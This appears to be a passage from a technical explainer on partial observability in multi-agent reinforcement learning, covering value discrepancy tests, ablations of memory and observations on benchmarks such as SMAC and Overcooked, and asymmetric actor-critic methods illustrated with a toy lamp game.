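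For the coin-tossing blind driver, the one-step method gives waiting a value of −3.00 and going −3.67, while full returns give −2.48 and −4.18. The one-step method uses the value of an average meeting, −3.33, for what comes next, but a wait always leads to the lamp at B, where this driver's future is worth −2.76. Both methods give −3.33 as the average value of a meeting, so the difference shows up only when we compare them action by action.

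Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP. They also prove that if at least one policy based on the current observation produces a discrepancy in a POMDP, then almost every such policy does. In the lamp game, for example, a blind driver who goes with any probability strictly between 0 and 1 produces a discrepancy, while one who always goes or always waits does not.

In some POMDPs the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Allen and colleagues construct one, Parity Check, in which a player sees two colours in turn and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. Neither colour alone carries any information about the reward, so every observation has an expected return of zero under both methods. To detect such cases, they add a small random memory and measure again. In an MDP the discrepancy should stay at zero, but in Parity Check almost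 any one-bit memory produced a discrepancy.

The measure can also guide training. Allen and colleagues gave a recurrent PPO agent two value networks with different settings of λ and penalised the difference between them. On four hard problems, including Battleship and a Pac-Man with short-range sensors, this agent performed significantly better than ordinary recurrent PPO and PPO without memory. The theorems apply to converged estimates, so a discrepancy early in training may only mean that the networks are inaccurate.

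### Why a pass does not carry over to other players

Every check so far applies to particular players behaving in a particular way. Suppose the recorded driver could see the lamp, waited at A and went at B. Every Go in that record paid 1 and every wait paid 0, so the past does not help predict the payoff. A blind driver who trusted the record would learn to go every time, which is worth −15 against the lamp reader. Shi and colleagues exclude such data by requiring that the recorded actions depend only on the observation under test. Random actions meet this requirement and also include the choices that a competent player avoids.

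How much memory a view needs to pass the test also depends on how the players behave. A blind driver who waits once and then alternates can always tell the colour from the last move, so a window of one move passes, but that window fails for the driver who tosses coins. Changing the partner can also reverse the result, since a blind view passes against a partner who always waits. If the partner is still learning, even a sufficient view can fail because the payoffs drift.

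*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of changing partners. In its game, four agents each choose an action and predict everyone else's, and all share a reward for accurate predictions. An agent normally sees its two neighbours' previous actions, but "blind" agents see nothing.

| Agent | With the partners it trained with | With two partners replaced by fixed policies |
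|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Network without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent network, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Network without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Agents that train together can settle on predictable actions, so they do not need observations. The researchers then trained new agents with two fixed partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. The recurrent agents learned to predict the cycles, the agents without memory did worse, and the blind agents failed. The rules and observations were the same in both experiments.

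### Removing and adding information

Ablations measure how much information adds to reward. The experimenter changes what the learner receives, retrains it and compares scores. Against the lamp reader, a perfect learner would average 5.00 with the lamp in view, 4.74 with a memory but no view of the lamp, and 0.36 with neither.

The usual first test is to give the player memory and see whether it performs better. A reliable gain suggests that past observations contain useful information that the current one lacks, but a recurrent network may also train better or worse for unrelated reasons. If there is no gain, the task may not need memory, or the learning algorithm may have failed to use it.

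Giving the learner the global state, including any memory the other players have, sets an upper bound on what the learner could recover through memory. If a well-trained learner gains nothing from the state, there is little reason to look for a better summary of the past. A gain is harder to interpret, because part of it may be impossible for any player to achieve without the state, like the last 0.26 in the lamp game.

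The experimenter can also remove the observation, perhaps leaving only a clock. If the score barely drops, the task does not test whether the agent can use what it sees. This check needs care, because in the lamp game a blind driver with a memory loses little even though the partner reacts to the lamp at every meeting. The driver can work out the lamp's colour without seeing it.

### How much popular benchmarks require

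The best-known result of this kind concerns the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), where each learning agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in AI. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained agents that saw only the time step and their own identity number. The training used two standard algorithms: MAPPO, which is PPO with a value estimate based on global information, and QMIX, which combines the agents' individual action values into a team value.

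The MAPPO agents that saw only the clock did as well as agents with normal observations on several maps. On others they did much worse but still won often. Neither algorithm learned a good clock-only policy on four maps. The original battles started with the same units in the same places and contained little randomness, so a memorised sequence of moves could win. If the start and the rules are fully deterministic, a team needs no state information beyond the clock.

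Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict trained value estimates with all the features blanked out. Predictions from the time step alone had an error between 5% and 10% of the average value for most of a battle.

Their replacement, SMACv2, draws the units and starting positions at random and gives each unit its true sight and attack range. The clock-only policy failed on every map. The best algorithms won about half their battles when the sides were equal and very few when 20 units faced 23. In an extra challenge, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. Agents nearly solved some of these battles when all of them could see the enemies, but struggled to win even a modest share under this restriction.

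In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents need memory in 37 cooperative scenarios. They trained PPO agents with and without recurrent networks, using ten random seeds per scenario. They counted memory as useful if it raised scores significantly and helped predict the agent's actions beyond what the current observation predicted. They also checked whether one agent's private information helped predict a teammate's actions beyond what the teammate itself knew.

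| Benchmark | Scenarios where memory raised scores | Scenarios where private information mattered |
|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX (StarCraft-like battles), original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robots with several controllers) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
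| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Memory raised scores in 16 of the 37 scenarios, although the agents' actions depended on their history in all of them. The SMAX row seems hard to reconcile with the clock-only result on SMAC. The simulators and tests differ, and a recurrent network can also count steps, so part of its advantage might come from knowing the time step.

The zero for Hanabi is weak evidence about the game itself, whose players must work out their own cards from clues. Tessera and colleagues attribute it to these PPO variants failing to make good use of recurrence. They stress that all their measurements describe the policies these algorithms learned, and that a stronger algorithm could give different results.

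*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar puzzle, because it deliberately adds hidden information to the game. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues first trained ten pairs of agents separately on the original game, in which both cooks see the whole kitchen, and then mixed the pairs. In the hardest kitchen, the average score fell from 163 with the original partner to 59 with a new one.

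When training episodes started from a wider range of situations, the score with new partners rose to 140. Most of the earlier drop therefore came from unfamiliar situations, not from missing information about the partners, so a poor score with a new partner does not by itself show that the observation is incomplete.

In OvercookedV2, each cook sees only a limited area, starting positions can be random, and only a cook near an indicator can see which recipe to make. In one kitchen, a cook who sees the recipe has to show it through their choice of ingredients. In that kitchen, self-play agents scored 172 with their own partners and 36 with new ones. A wider range of starting situations raised the score with new partners to 112. In the five other new layouts, none of the four training methods averaged more than 62 with new partners.

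That makes it less surprising that memory did not help in the 2026 tests, which paired agents with their training partners. Agents that train together can learn a shared signal, such as an ingredient on the middle counter, and react to it while it is in view. Research on new partners still uses the demonstration kitchen. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, one agent has to infer the dish from what its partner carries.

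Other recent benchmarks are designed to require memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) argues that most tests rely on simple methods, such as masking features or adding noise, and neglect cases such as an opponent's unknown intentions. It includes a task only if better handling of partial observability can improve performance on it. *MASBench* (2026) tests teams of language models on tasks that include a grid world where each agent sees only its surroundings. It examines memory along with rules for communicating and for choosing whom to message.

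### A value estimate that sees more than the policy

Policies are often trained in a simulator where the global state is available, even when they won't have access to it after training. Actor-critic methods make it easy to use this information. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values to guide the actor's training. Because the critic is discarded afterwards, it can take the global state as input even if the actor can't.

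*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) compared four inputs for the critic on SMAC. Joining all the agents' observations worked badly, especially with many agents, because the input became too large. The global state supplied by the game worked better but fell short on hard maps, since it omits details such as which attacks an agent has available. Adding the agent's own observation to the global state worked well, and removing the duplicated features sometimes helped further.

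On most maps, a critic with only the agent's own observation did about as well as one with global information. The clearest exception was a battle of 27 units against 30, where the median win rate was 69.5% with the local critic and 93.8% with the best global one. In Hanabi, adding the agent's own hidden cards to the critic's input made no real difference with two players, but with five it raised the average score from 20.75 to 23.04.

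A critic that sees only the global state can mislead the actor, because the actor's next action also depends on what the actor has observed. Suppose two drivers meet once, the partner reads the lamp, and the first driver can lean out beforehand to look at it for a penalty of 0.1. If the first driver looks, they go at B and wait at A, for an average reward of 0.5 before the penalty. Otherwise they wait and get 0.

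Suppose the driver currently looks half the time. A critic whose only input is the lamp assigns the meeting a value of 0 at A and 0.5 at B, where 0.5 is the average of 1 for drivers who looked and 0 for those who did not. Its average estimate for the meeting is therefore 0.25 whether or not the driver has looked, so looking appears only to reduce the return by 0.1. Training makes the driver look less often, which lowers the critic's value for B and leaves even less reason to look.

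A critic whose input also includes whether the driver looked assigns 1 to a driver who looked and found B, and 0 in the other three cases. Looking is then correctly valued at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and not looking at 0. The error comes from using the critic's value for the next state in place of the rewards that follow. An actor trained on complete returns, with the critic used only as a baseline, would avoid the error, but its updates would be noisier.

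Baisero and Amato (2021) prove in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that a state's value is generally not well defined if the policy uses its history, because the same state can follow histories of any length that lead to different behaviour. If the policy uses only the current observation, the value is well defined under a mild condition, but it is still generally a biased estimate of the policy's expected return. The bias disappears if observations also correspond one to one with states, because then nothing is hidden.

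Giving the critic both the history h and the state s fixes the problem, because h determines how the agent will behave and s determines how the environment will respond. Averaging V(h, s) over the states possible after h gives exactly V(h), the value the policy's update requires.

Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. In two of them, an agent at a fork must choose between heaven and hell, and it can learn which side is which only by visiting a priest. Only the critic with history and state led to a solution. The state-only critic gave the fork the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, so the visit earned no credit. The state-only critic was competitive in just one of the eight tasks.

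The same problem affects teams. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that two influential methods, MADDPG and COMA, popularised state-only critics, and calls such critics unsound under partial observability. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), critics with both history and state performed about the same as simpler ones in most environments, and usually better in environments that were complicated or where much was hidden. They had a clear advantage late in training in a chase where agents had to estimate their teammates' positions. In theory, they also add variance to the policy's updates. Their good performance may help explain why Yu and colleagues had good results with a global critic. The recurrent version of that critic has its own memory, and its best inputs include the agent's observation, so it comes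 close to having both the history and the state.

The extra information need not be the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the policy's updates stay unbiased with any privileged signal that depends on the state. The paper also proposes tests for choosing a useful signal, and in some experiments well-chosen signals matched or beat the full state. The history already determines the value that the update needs, so it is not obvious why the state should speed up learning. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) addresses this question with a convergence analysis for critics that are linear in their inputs.

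The critic may not need the full history either. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that the state and the policy's memory are enough for unbiased updates, because the past affects the policy's actions only through that memory. In the lamp example, the memory is the one bit that records whether the driver looked. The critic therefore needs no recurrent network of its own. In a simulated chase between two quadrotors that rely on vision, this critic learned faster and ended with better results than one with the full history. It also did slightly better than the state-only critic in an arena with walls, where the policy's history holds information that the state alone does not.
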